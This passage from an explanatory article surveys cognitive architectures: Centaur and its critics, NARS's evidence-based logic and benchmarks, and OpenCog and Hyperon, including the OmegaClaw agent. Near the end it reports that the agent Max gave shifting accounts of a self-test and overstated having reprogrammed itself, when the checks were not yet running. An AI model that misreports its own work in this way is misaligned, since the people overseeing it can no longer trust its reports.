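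The model describes Soar and ACT-R well, partly because its developers chose points on which they agreed. It leaves out emotion, mental imagery and a system's knowledge of its own thinking, on which there was no consensus. It does not settle whether memory for events is separate from memory for facts, or whether perception can drive movement without going through working memory. The two-task experiments had raised the second question for ACT-R. The model also does not commit to particular formulas, so it cannot predict how long someone will take to do a sum. Researchers can still test its overall structure, and have compared it with patterns of brain activity. Goertzel has used it as a checklist for LLMs.

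### Centaur, a language model of people

An ACT-R modeller has to write rules for each new experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained one LLM to predict people's responses in many experiments. They turned 160 psychology experiments into text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and how they responded. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, and in many, people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payouts.

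The team built Centaur by adding a small set of new weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number, to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The team trained only the new weights, and only to predict the human responses.

The table shows each model's average loss on people's responses (lower is better).

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
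| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the first row, Centaur's loss corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the choices people actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised cognitive models. It beat those models in all but one experiment. It also predicted response times better, and its network activity predicted the brain activity of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did.

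The comparison put the cognitive models at somewhat of a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit them to each person separately, but here one set of parameters was used for everyone. In the third row, the cognitive model used parameters from a version with two options. Its score of 0.98 is barely better than the 1.10 expected from guessing among three. None of the 14 baseline models came from Soar or ACT-R, as Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong*. Orr's co-authors include Lebiere and Peter Pirolli, who ran the experiment with the hippie in the park.

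### The dispute over Centaur

Orr and colleagues object mainly that Centaur has no mechanism that anyone can state in terms of cognition. A theory of the mind should rule some things out. ACT-R's base-level formula, for instance, does not allow an unused memory to grow stronger. If Psych-101 had contained data from people whose unused memories did grow stronger, Centaur could have learned to predict them just as well. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that the model lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. In their tests, its short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike people's, according to the University of Bristol.

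The original paper contains a partial answer. The Centaur team used another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, to explain how people had chosen between two products with four expert ratings each. Its output was a two-step strategy in which people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. The team turned this into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the new model did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product the best expert preferred, even though the other had more positive ratings. A revised model that mixed the two strategies fitted the data as well as Centaur did, with a score of 71.7 against Centaur's 72.5 (lower is better), and people can understand it. So Centaur can help researchers find a theory even though it is not a theory itself. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step.

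Another objection is that Centaur predicts people's habits and largely ignores the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in people's earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat them. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J", Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four. When they left only the list of choices, it still beat those models on two.

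Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The instruction to answer "J" is weak evidence. Centaur was meant to predict a person's choices, and the transcript showed that this person was pressing other keys too, so a sensible human forecaster would also have ignored the instruction. The result with only the choices is stronger evidence, but it also shows that the cognitive models failed to capture simple habits. Centaur did significantly better with the full text in every case, so it was using some information about the task.

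A model can also predict each next choice well and still behave unlike a person when it runs on its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give the example of a program that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice. It will usually be right, but when it makes the choices itself, it will never switch. In one of their tests, one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. When Centaur ran on its own, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama did better. The benchmark in this test was a simulated learner, but Centaur also differed from real people in two other tasks.

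One of those tasks gave people either one or six free choices between two options. People explore more when they have more choices left, but Namazova and colleagues did not find this pattern in Centaur. Binz and colleagues had used the same task as evidence for Centaur, because the model earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and seemed to explore in a similar way. The two teams measured different things, and a model can earn a similar total to people while making different choices from round to round.

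The Centaur team did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's findings before the article appeared, but its later research bears on the dispute. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a larger dataset with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Centaur predicted responses in new tasks better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This counts against the idea that it had merely memorised its training experiments, but does not rule out the shortcut, since a habit of repeating choices could carry over to new tasks.

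The same paper found that training a base model to follow instructions or reason step by step, as developers do to make chatbots, made its predictions of human responses less accurate. The gap between base and trained models grew over successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Developers reward correct answers, but a model of people also has to predict their mistakes. Giving the models a participant's age, nationality and other details hardly helped them predict that person's responses.

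Two members of the team, Binz and Schulz, have since returned to explicit mechanisms. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026), they built a model called CORE from established ideas about memory. It stores associations in layers, records mainly what it failed to predict, and forgets at a rate that depends on context. They fitted it to 7 million choices from 137 experiments. CORE predicted new sessions better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, with about 100,000 times fewer parameters. If Binz and Schulz used the published Centaur, which was trained only on Psych-101, CORE had an advantage because it was trained on other sessions from all these studies.

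Binz and Schulz also ran CORE on its own, the kind of test Namazova and colleagues had asked for. It reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported in people. Without forgetting, it reproduced 42, and with a single layer, only 22. It did worst on language and social judgement, where it reproduced 7 of 12 effects, probably because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments. Centaur had a great deal of general knowledge from Llama's training on ordinary text.

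## How NARS reasons with too little knowledge and time

Soar, ACT-R and LIDA assign different mental functions to different modules. Wang designed NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) to learn, plan and remember using a single technique, reasoning from uncertain beliefs. NARS has no axioms, or statements that a reasoner takes for granted, because any of its beliefs can change.

### A definition and the design that follows from it

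*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A program that sorts a list has enough of both, since its programmer gave it a correct procedure and it has time to finish. But a doctor in an emergency may never have seen this combination of symptoms, has to act before all the test results arrive, and may change her mind when a late result comes in. Wang treats this shortage of knowledge and resources as the normal working condition of an intelligent system.

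New tasks can arrive at any moment, and a correct answer may be useless if it comes too late. NARS therefore works in real time, giving the best answer it has found so far, which it may later replace with a better one. It also has to accept any input that its formal language can express, including tasks for which it has no procedure and information that contradicts its beliefs. Every belief has to stay open to revision because a future observation could contradict it.

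Wang's definition requires a system to try to adapt, but not to succeed. A system that learns from its past still counts as adaptive even if the world then changes and the lesson makes things worse. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that success at tasks should count for slightly more, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. This seems right, because otherwise a system could count as highly intelligent while rarely succeeding at anything.

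### Two numbers for each belief

NARS judges how true a statement is by the evidence it has met. For "ravens are black", a black raven is positive evidence, a white raven is negative and a parrot is irrelevant, according to Temple University's *Measurements of Uncertainty*, a page from Wang's course. If w is the total amount of evidence and w<sup>+</sup> the positive part, the belief has a frequency f and a confidence c:

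f = w<sup>+</sup> / w and c = w / (w + k),

where k is a constant, usually 1. Suppose NARS has met ten ravens, nine of them black. Then f is 9/10, or 0.90, and c is 10/11, or about 0.91. With 90 black ravens out of 100, f would still be 0.90, but c would be 0.99.

Confidence measures how well the frequency will stand up to new evidence. If the next raven is white, the frequency drops to 0.82 in the first case but only to 0.89 in the second. High confidence does not mean that the frequency is close to the true proportion, since all 100 ravens might come from one unusual flock. Nor does Wang treat frequency as a probability, because the system cannot know whether it will ever settle at a fixed value. (OpenCog's probabilistic logic borrows from Wang's but mixes in probability theory, which he considers inconsistent.)

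To choose between answers to a question, NARS combines the two numbers into an expectation, e = c(f − ½) + ½. Suppose one remedy has worked 19 times out of 20 and another has worked every time but has had few trials. The second remedy needs six successes to match the first one's expectation if k = 1, and nine if k = 2. In *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, Wang (2012) calls k a "personality parameter" because a higher value makes the system more cautious and there may be no best value.

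### Deduction, induction and revision

Suppose NARS believes that the animal in a tree is a bird and that birds fly, each with f = 0.9 and c = 0.9. Deduction gives the conclusion that the animal flies. Its two numbers are

f = f<sub>1</sub>f<sub>2</sub> = 0.81 and c = f<sub>1</sub>f<sub>2</sub>c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub> ≈ 0.66.

Confidence falls only from 0.9 to 0.66, but the equivalent amount of evidence falls from 9 pieces to 1.9. Combining this conclusion with another belief as strong as the original premises would give a confidence of 0.43. NARS can therefore follow a long chain of reasoning, but it assigns low confidence to the final conclusion unless the beliefs along the chain are very strong.

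Induction runs from cases to a general statement. From "ravens fly" and "ravens are birds", NARS concludes that birds fly. If the subscript 1 stands for the first of these beliefs and 2 for the second, then

f = f<sub>1</sub> and c = f<sub>2</sub>c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub> / (f<sub>2</sub>c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub> + k).

With all four values at 0.9, the result is f = 0.90 and c ≈ 0.42. Ravens count as at most one piece of evidence about birds, however many NARS has observed, so the confidence from a single induction cannot exceed 0.5 when k is 1.

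A related rule, abduction, works from shared properties. If robins and birds are both animals, NARS takes this as weak evidence that robins are birds. The same rule gives equally weak evidence that tigers are birds, because tigers are also animals. NARS has to correct such guesses with further evidence, such as the fact that birds have feathers and tigers do not.

NARS uses revision to combine evidence for the same statement from separate sources. If sparrows provide the same evidence as ravens that birds fly, the frequency stays at 0.90 and the confidence rises from 0.42 to 0.59. If NARS then learns that penguins are birds that do not fly, and holds "penguins fly" with a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 0.9, "birds fly" ends up with f = 0.60 and c ≈ 0.69. The exception weakens the belief without refuting it, and the confidence rises because NARS has more evidence.

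In classical logic, a single contradiction lets a reasoner derive any statement. NARS tolerates contradictions because each conclusion must share terms with the beliefs it is derived from. Conflicting evidence about whether birds swim may leave it without a clear answer about whether robins swim, but has no effect on its belief that water is a liquid.

During revision, NARS must avoid counting the same observation twice. Each belief therefore carries a record of the inputs behind it, and NARS merges two beliefs only if their records do not overlap. Otherwise, it keeps the belief with the higher confidence. The records have a maximum length, so NARS can still count old evidence twice if the shared inputs are no longer in both records.

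### How priorities divide the time

NARS cannot combine every belief with every other, so it has to select which ones get processing time. It groups its beliefs and tasks (new information, questions and goals) under concepts. The concept "robin", for example, holds every belief and task that mentions robins.

In each cycle, NARS picks a concept, then a task and a belief from within it, and applies whichever rules fit the pair. For example, if the task is the question "are robins animals?" and the belief is that robins are birds, NARS creates a new question, "are birds animals?", because the answer would let it deduce an answer to the original.

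NARS chooses each item at random, with a probability roughly proportional to the item's priority, a number between 0 and 1. A belief with a priority of 0.8 is chosen about four times as often as one with 0.2. The lower-priority belief is still chosen sometimes, which matters because its priority may be too low.

Priorities fade with time and rise when an item is relevant to what NARS is working on. If a belief supplies a better answer to a question, its priority goes up and the question's goes down, since NARS has now partly dealt with the question. When a store is full, a new item replaces the one with the lowest priority. ACT-R's activation also depends on recent use and context, but Anderson's group fitted it to human memory, whereas Wang uses priorities to ration computer time.

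As a result, NARS can forget a belief it later needs, or answer the same question differently at different times. Wang accepts both as consequences of limited resources. How serious they are in practice depends on how well the priorities work, a part of the design that is less settled than the logic. *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025), an introduction to the project, lists the control mechanism among the main subjects of current development.

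### Tests against Q-learning

Patrick Hammer developed OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version of NARS for practical use. In *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, Hammer (2022) compared ONA with Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates of the future reward for each action in each situation. It updates these estimates as it acts, much as Soar updates the values of its operators.

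ONA instead gathers evidence for rules such as "if the enemy is straight ahead and the ship shoots, it scores a hit". When the goal is a hit, ONA takes the action with the strongest support. If no action has enough support, it makes the rule's condition a new goal, in this case getting the enemy straight ahead, and looks for an action that achieves it. Both systems also try random actions.

The table shows the average results at the end of ten runs, each 10,000 steps long.

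| Task and measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong, share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without the stop action, share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot on a grid, food items collected | 91 | 87 |

The only large difference was in the first version of Pong. There the bat kept moving until the player stopped it, so the effect of doing nothing depended on an earlier action. Q-learning assumes that the current situation and action are enough to predict what comes next, but the input gave only the ball's position relative to the bat, not the bat's movement. ONA, which keeps a list of recent events, learned to use the stop action in seven runs out of ten, while the Q-learner never did. A Q-learner that also received the bat's movement might have done as well. The robot task is best treated as a draw, since Hammer describes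 Q-learning as slightly ahead at the end but his figures show ONA ahead.

These environments were tiny. In Space Invaders and Pong, the learner's input showed only whether the target was to the left, to the right or aligned. Space Invaders had four actions, so a Q-table for it needs about a dozen numbers. The robot had six possible inputs. By 2015, DeepMind had trained neural networks to play both games from screen images. Hammer also switched off the part of ONA that reasons with general knowledge, to keep the comparison simple. His results show that a reasoner can learn simple behaviour by counting evidence, but they do not test most of Wang's logic.

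A second comparison had mixed results. Beikmohammadi (2022), in *NARS vs. Reinforcement learning*, ran ONA and a Q-learner once each on seven small tasks. All but the game Flappy Bird had between 16 and 500 possible states. Q-learning did better at Flappy Bird, walking along a cliff and driving a taxi. ONA did better on four versions of a frozen lake that the agent had to cross without falling into a hole. In two of these, the ice was slippery and the agent moved in its chosen direction only a third of the time, and only ONA learned to cross.

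The set-up favoured each learner in some tasks. In the cliff and taxi tasks, the Q-learner received penalties for mistakes, such as −100 for stepping off the cliff, while ONA learned only whether it had finished. On the slippery ice, the Q-learner's learning rate of 0.7 was unsuitable because each new outcome replaced 70% of the old estimate, which makes it hard to average over random slips. Beikmohammadi acknowledges that other settings might have changed the result, but considers it an advantage that ONA needed less tuning.

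*Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, 2022) tested memory, which is more directly relevant to Wang's idea of adaptation. The learners balanced a pole on a moving cart, first under one set of conditions, then under changed conditions, and then under the original ones again. Only NARS performed about as well in the last phase as in the first. This suggests that it kept its old knowledge while learning something new, though the task was again a small one. There is also a question about the inputs, since ONA cannot use raw numbers. Hammer says that the learners in an earlier cart-pole comparison received their inputs in different forms, which made its results weaker evidence.

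### Wang's view of language models

In slides for a talk, *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, Wang (2025) grants that LLMs are simple and efficient, often behave like people, and solve many reasoning problems. In his view, they solve these problems without a reasoning mechanism, so their reasoning lacks validity, reliability and a justification that others can inspect.

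Wang's argument depends on distinguishing two meanings of the word "rule". "Lightning is followed by thunder" is a piece of knowledge, which a system can learn, doubt and revise. "From P, and if P then Q, derive Q" is a step that a reasoner carries out automatically, whatever P and Q are about. NARS learns the first kind of rule and has the second kind built in. An LLM learns everything from data. Wang thinks that an LLM taught a rule of logic acquires it as one more piece of knowledge, which it may or may not apply.

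Wang's argument predicts that LLMs will make errors, but not how many. He notes that a new model usually fixes some of the failures found in the last one, but he does not say how low the error rate would have to be to count against his argument. His point about justification is also weaker when the result can be checked independently. For example, if software verifies an LLM's proof, the proof is valid however the model found it.

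Wang's definition of intelligence gives him a separate reason to distinguish NARS from LLMs. He requires a system to adapt throughout its lifetime, and calls a fixed ability the opposite of intelligence. An LLM adapts to the text it is given, but its weights don't change in ordinary use. In an abstract for another talk, Wang describes NARS as a "fundamentally different vision of AGI" from the one that LLMs imply.

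Wang does not reject LLMs altogether, and lists them among the tools NARS could use. According to Temple University's *Exploring Artificial General Intelligence with Professor Pei Wang* (2025), a summary of an interview, he sees NARS and deep learning as complementary, and thinks NARS needs neither massive datasets nor extraordinary computing power. The tests against Q-learning fit that description, but they don't show how much data or computing power NARS would need for tasks as varied as those LLMs handle.

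### Joining NARS to a language model

An LLM could help people work with Narsese, the formal language they have to use to give NARS information. Narsese is hard to read and write. *DriftScript* (2026) argues that this difficulty slows debugging and discourages people outside a small group of specialists, and it introduces a simpler language that a program translates into Narsese.

Peter Isaev and Hammer's *NARS-GPT* lets people use ordinary English. GPT-4 turns each sentence into a logical form, and ONA stores it, reasons with it and tracks the evidence. The system compares numerical representations of words to avoid creating separate concepts for those with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the system selects memories that are recent or similar to the question and includes them in GPT-4's prompt. It can then report which memories support the answer and how certain it is. Its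 memory lasts beyond a single conversation and is not limited by how much text GPT-4 can process at once.

The developers provide tests that compare the system with GPT-4 alone. One uses short induction puzzles, such as guessing the colour of a swan after learning that another swan is white. The project's page has instructions for running the tests but no scores. The puzzles are also too simple to show whether the long-term memory is useful.

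Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, built a larger test of 1,000 English logic problems adapted from an existing collection. Each requires between one and nine steps of reasoning. In one problem, Jasiah loves drawings and values creativity, and anyone who does both is artistic. The question is whether he is not innovative. The right answer is "uncertain", because nothing connects these facts with being innovative. A program takes a version of each problem written in standard logical notation and translates it into Narsese. ONA runs for 20 cycles before it receives the question, and the frequency of its answer determines whether it counts as "true", "false" or "uncertain".

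The collection does not measure how well NARS reasons, because Gabriel and Wang kept only the problems that ONA answered correctly. They also report that some translations imply more than the original. For example, "if A, then B or C" becomes two rules, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". Each problem's premises are fixed and consistent, so the problems do not include the conflicting evidence that NARS was designed to handle.

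Gabriel and Wang also trained Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, on the problems to choose one of the three answers directly, without writing any Narsese. They call its behaviour encouraging but report no accuracy. The work therefore gives no measured result for their full proposal, in which a language model translates the English and NARS does the reasoning.

*PCRLLM* (2025) has the LLM do the reasoning instead, but requires each step to follow Wang's logic. The project chose this logic partly because it handles the vagueness of ordinary language and because revision can merge the judgements of several LLMs that disagree. Merging them risks double counting again, because revision requires separate evidence and the LLMs probably learned from much of the same text. If three of them repeat a claim from one popular web page, revision would count it as three pieces of evidence and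 give the combined belief too much confidence.

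## How OpenCog combines several algorithms in one knowledge store

OpenCog, Goertzel's main project, gives several very different algorithms access to the same memory, in the hope that one can continue where another gets stuck. Wang, by contrast, wanted a single technique to do all the work of a mind. Goertzel built OpenCog's predecessor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, with Pennachin, Wang and others. The team released large parts of that system as open-source software in 2008 under the name OpenCog.

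### The Atomspace

OpenCog keeps its knowledge in the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links, both of which the project calls atoms. A node might represent the concept "cup" or a particular person. Each link has a type that specifies what the connection means, for example that one thing is a kind of another or that one statement implies another. Atoms can also carry numbers, so an implication can have a probability and, like a belief in NARS, a confidence.

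An Atomspace link can join any number of nodes, rather than just two as in most networks, and it can also point to another link. For example, if Ana thinks the cup is in the kitchen, one link connects the cup to the kitchen, and a second connects Ana to the first link. The first link can have a low probability, so the system can record Ana's belief even if its own evidence suggests the cup is in the meeting room. An ordinary graph database could store this only by adding extra nodes, which every search would have to treat specially. Alexey Potapov, one of the developers, gives this as a reason for building a new kind of store in *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023).

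The Atomspace can also hold programs, since a program is a tree of operations and a tree is a simple network. A fact, a rule, a procedure for fetching cups and a record of yesterday's search can therefore all share a format, and any algorithm in OpenCog can in principle read and build on what another has written. Soar, by contrast, keeps its rules, facts and episodes in separate memories.

### Logic, evolution and attention

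Three of the main algorithms are Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), MOSES and ECAN. PLN draws uncertain conclusions and can work forward from what the system knows or backward from a question to the facts that would answer it.

MOSES finds programs by a process similar to breeding. It starts with a small program, makes many variants, scores them on the task and makes more variants from the best ones. Several populations develop separately, each from its own starting program. MOSES also rewrites programs into a standard form and uses statistics about the successful ones to choose which changes to try next.

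ECAN allocates attention among atoms by giving each one a number for short-term importance and another for long-term importance. When an atom proves useful to PLN or MOSES, its short-term importance rises, and some of the increase spreads along its links. The atoms with the highest short-term importance make up OpenCog's working memory. The other algorithms use these numbers, together with their own criteria, to select what to process. NARS uses its priorities for much the same purpose.

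OpenCog also has a pattern miner, which searches the Atomspace for recurring structures, and two methods of forming new concepts. One groups similar concepts and the other blends existing ones.

### What happens when logic gets stuck

Goertzel expects these algorithms to show "cognitive synergy", meaning that they help each other when one would get stuck alone. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) gives the example of a system that has concluded that Bob is nice and could then conclude that he is helpful, either by logic or by evolving a program.

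Suppose the system has records of 25 nice people, of whom 15 helped when someone asked them. PLN therefore gives Bob a 60% chance of helping, but the system needs a more certain answer before it relies on him. PLN works backward from "Bob is helpful", searching for anything else that implies helpfulness, but finds nothing, so it cannot make the estimate more certain.

The system now passes the problem to MOSES, which starts with the program "predict that nice people help" and tries variants of it on the 25 records. Adding a condition about height makes no difference, but adding "and is not busy" does. Of the 15 people who were not busy, 14 helped, compared with only one of the 10 who were busy. The system translates this program into a pair of implications that PLN can use.

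PLN can now look into whether Bob is busy. If his calendar suggests an 80% chance that he is free, the probability that he will help is

0.8 × 14/15 + 0.2 × 1/10 ≈ 0.77.

The first product covers the case where Bob is free, and the second covers the case where he is busy. NARS's deduction rule would keep only the first product, giving a frequency of 0.75. The difference is small here but grows when the first step is more doubtful.

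ECAN could also have helped. If the system had recently been arranging meetings, "busy" would have high short-term importance and MOSES would probably try it early. Otherwise, MOSES might test hundreds of irrelevant properties first. Some of those would fit 25 records by chance, so the system would need to give the new implications fairly low confidence until it had more evidence.

When Soar cannot choose a step, it creates a substate that uses the same kind of rules and operators as the original problem. OpenCog instead passes the problem to an algorithm that searches in a different way. Goertzel sees the same pattern when someone gives up on a problem and the answer comes to mind later. On his account, the problem moved to unconscious processes after conscious thought got stuck.

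### How an experiment could detect synergy

Goertzel's paper gives a formula for how stuck a process is. For each result the process might achieve, the system estimates how far that result would advance its goals and how likely the process is to achieve it, with a confidence for each estimate. It multiplies these four numbers for each result, then subtracts the highest product from 1. Suppose PLN's best result scores 0.9 for advancing the goals but has only a 0.1 chance of being achieved, and both confidences are 0.9. The product is about 0.07, so PLN's stuckness is 0.93.

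The paper then measures the synergy between two processes by how often exactly one of them is stuck. This is not enough by itself. A chess program and a speech recogniser would score highly, because each does well where the other fails, but neither could help the other. A further condition, which Goertzel offers as a conjecture, comes closer to the idea. It compares the costs of two routes to the same answer:

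cost of translating the problem for B + cost of solving it with B + cost of translating the answer back ≪ cost of solving it with A alone.

Goertzel suggests that two processes must be similar enough that translating between them takes little computation, but different enough that they don't fail on the same problems. He calls his arguments about synergy in OpenCog "hand-wavy" and says nobody had yet systematically tested whether its two ways of forming concepts help each other.

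Nine years later, in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, a post about that year's AGI conference, Goertzel proposed a suitable experiment. Researchers would run the system with none of the processes under study, with each one alone, with each pair and with all of them. Suppose the basic system solves 10% of a set of problems, 30% with PLN added, 25% with MOSES added and 65% with both. If each process added only the problems it could solve alone, the total could be at most 45% (the original 10%, plus 20% from PLN and 15% from MOSES). At least 20% of the problems must therefore have needed both. Every version would have to be given the same computing time, since otherwise the extra time might explain the gain.

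In that post, Goertzel says his team does not yet have the tests for such comparisons. He also says the project could go wrong if its parts fail to "synergize." Neither the paper nor the post reports a measured gain from combining processes, so neither gives experimental support for the main claim behind OpenCog's design.

The team plans to build ten test environments, including a maze, a robot garden, a collection of software projects and a virtual science laboratory. It would train narrow AI systems on each test to check that the test was neither trivial nor impossible. If an agent did badly in the maze, researchers could give it a perfect map. If the agent then navigated well, they would know that its own map had been the problem.

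A harder problem is that general intelligence might appear only when all the parts are present. A system with 20 mechanisms might do far better than one with any 19 of them. Goertzel replies that a good component should still improve some results when added early, even if most of its benefit comes later. This makes gradual testing reasonable but still incomplete. Researchers could test only a few of the more than one million possible combinations of 20 mechanisms, and a supporter could always blame a failure on the missing parts.

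### Virtual dogs, robots and unfinished parts

At the Memphis conference in 2008, members of the Novamente team described virtual dogs in the online world Second Life that learned tricks, such as fetching, from a person's demonstrations, rewards and corrections. This showed that the software could learn simple behaviour from a teacher in a simulated world. It did not test synergy, because a dog's learning to fetch is not evidence that one algorithm helped another that was stuck.

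Goertzel also worked with the roboticist David Hanson on Sophia, a humanoid robot that became famous for its conversations. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, he recalls that Sophia ran several interesting AI subsystems but was less savvy and self-aware than it appeared. He says he tried to make this clear, but many people still thought the robot was as human as it looked. Its public appearances are therefore poor evidence of what its software could do.

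Novamente also had practical uses, mainly in language processing and signal analysis, which Goertzel and colleagues describe as limited.

Important parts of the design were still missing from OpenCog in 2017. Each algorithm was supposed to choose its next step by looking for patterns in the system's history, but the algorithms did not do so systematically. Some of their code was outside the Atomspace, where the system could not examine it as knowledge. Most work also represented each concept, such as "cat", with a single node. According to the theory behind the design, advanced general intelligence would also need concepts spread across many nodes and links, as in a neural network.

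### Why the developers rebuilt it as Hyperon

OpenCog proved hard to scale up and to use. Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected it to Torch, a deep-learning library, to combine logic with neural networks. The combination was inefficient because OpenCog ran considerably slower than the neural-network software, especially when that software used graphics chips. Around 2020, several developers began planning an almost complete rebuild, which became OpenCog Hyperon.

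Hyperon keeps the idea of the Atomspace and adds a programming language called MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) describes MeTTa as the system's lowest-level "language of thought". Goertzel had long advised AGI researchers against inventing languages because he had seen people spend 30 years on a language and little time on AGI. He made an exception for MeTTa, since his team had already built several prototypes and knew what it needed.

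A MeTTa program is a set of atoms in the Atomspace, and it runs by matching patterns. Suppose the Atomspace contains two rules: frogs are green, and anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog. It also contains the facts that Fritz croaks and eats flies. If a user asks whether Fritz is green, MeTTa uses the first rule to reduce the question to whether he is a frog. It then uses the second rule to check whether he croaks and eats flies, finds both facts, and answers "true".

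The user can also put a variable in place of the name, and MeTTa will use the same rules to find Fritz. Most programming languages would need separate code for that search. If the user asks about Sam and the Atomspace has no facts about him, MeTTa returns the unresolved condition, whether Sam croaks and eats flies, instead of "false". Another process could then look for the missing facts.

Because the rules are atoms, a program can look them up, add to them or delete them. A reasoning process could therefore inspect and rewrite its own code. This flexibility also makes mistakes easier. One developer used a comma to mean a pair of items, and the code broke when a later version of MeTTa gave commas a special meaning. MeTTa can also call outside software, including neural networks, but it cannot inspect that software in the same way.

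### An LLM as one component

The Hyperon design lets an LLM appear as a specialised part of the Atomspace. A MeTTa program could send it a pattern with a missing piece, such as where cups are usually kept. Software would translate the pattern into a plain-language question and turn the LLM's answer back into atoms. Potapov compares such networks to reflexes or skills controlled by explicit knowledge and reasoning. Mindplex's *ELI5*, an introduction to the project that quotes its white paper, likewise says Hyperon is meant to make extensive use of LLMs "without putting them in charge".

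Potapov doubts that adding a knowledge network to an existing LLM through its prompts would lead to human-level AGI, but he also identifies two large obstacles to his own approach. The Atomspace would have to hold at least as much information as an LLM takes in during training, and its explicit knowledge would have to be less brittle than symbolic knowledge has usually been. In 2023, the developers tested a prototype distributed Atomspace with 300 million atoms on five servers. They called the response times encouraging but gave no figures. Atoms and tokens are different units, but LLMs train on trillions of tokens, so the prototype was probably far below the scale Potapov had in mind.

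### Hyperon in 2026

Much of what works in Hyperon is infrastructure. The software index PyPI (2026) lists a February release of the main package, version 0.2.10. *About Hyperon Experimental* describes Hyperon's MeTTa interpreter as a reference version for experiments and prototypes.

A newer program, PeTTa, translates MeTTa into the logic language Prolog. Patrick Hammer, who also developed ONA, reports in *MeTTa language transpiler* that PeTTa is on average at least about 500 times faster than the main interpreter. The figure partly reflects the slowness of that interpreter, which lacks most of the usual optimisations. TrueAGI's *PeTTa v1.0* says that PeTTa is ready for production and that people use it for robotics and real-time reasoning. MORK, another project, is a faster engine for the Atomspace. *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon* says MORK could speed up some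 important uses by thousands to millions of times, but presents this as potential, not a result.

OmegaClaw, an AI agent framework first developed by Hammer, is the easiest part of Hyperon for ordinary users to try. Its core is about 200 lines of MeTTa. The agent runs continuously, keeps long-term memories in the Atomspace and can use both PLN and Wang's logic. ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core* labels the framework experimental and lists Anthropic's Claude models as the default LLMs.

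OmegaClaw does not yet follow Hyperon's plan for LLMs. According to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide for developers, the LLM coordinates the two logic engines. In 2023, Goertzel had argued that systems of this kind, as distinct from those in which an LLM is just one component, would not lead to AGI with the full range of human abilities. In his post about the 2026 conference, he acknowledges the gap between OmegaClaw and the plan, and says that he and his colleagues are moving control from the LLM to the Atomspace step by step.

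In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes conversations with Max Botnick, the first OmegaClaw agent. Goertzel had used several LLMs to write a mathematical paper on when honesty is the best policy for an intelligent system. Max objected that an agent cannot correct false beliefs about itself if it cannot detect them, and proposed regular checks that compare the agent's beliefs across contexts. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem to the paper.

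This was a good objection, but the conversation is weak evidence for Hyperon. Max supported its point with an earlier test of seven beliefs about itself. It first wrote that five were inflated and that only a colleague's challenge had exposed them, but later wrote that the colleague had caught two. According to the post's subtitle, Max reprogrammed itself, but when Goertzel asked a few days later, Max replied that it had built the checks but they were not yet running in its main loop.

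Goertzel says that Max uses ordinary LLMs with a "thin but real" layer of Hyperon memory and reasoning. Max does not yet have advanced control of its reasoning or a way to invent new concepts, both of which are central to the design. He finds that OmegaClaw agents have more of a mind of their own than ordinary chatbots and agents, but this is an impression from conversation. To find out what Hyperon adds, his team would need to run the same LLM in an ordinary agent scaffold, with plain text notes as memory, and give both agents the same tasks.

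## Why language models grew and hand-built architectures did not

To give Soar, LIDA or OpenCog a new ability, developers usually had to write knowledge for it and make that knowledge work with the rest of the system. LLM developers could train a larger network on more text, and later train it further on solving problems. This is largely why extra money and computing power improved LLMs more than the hand-built architectures.

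### Where the knowledge came from

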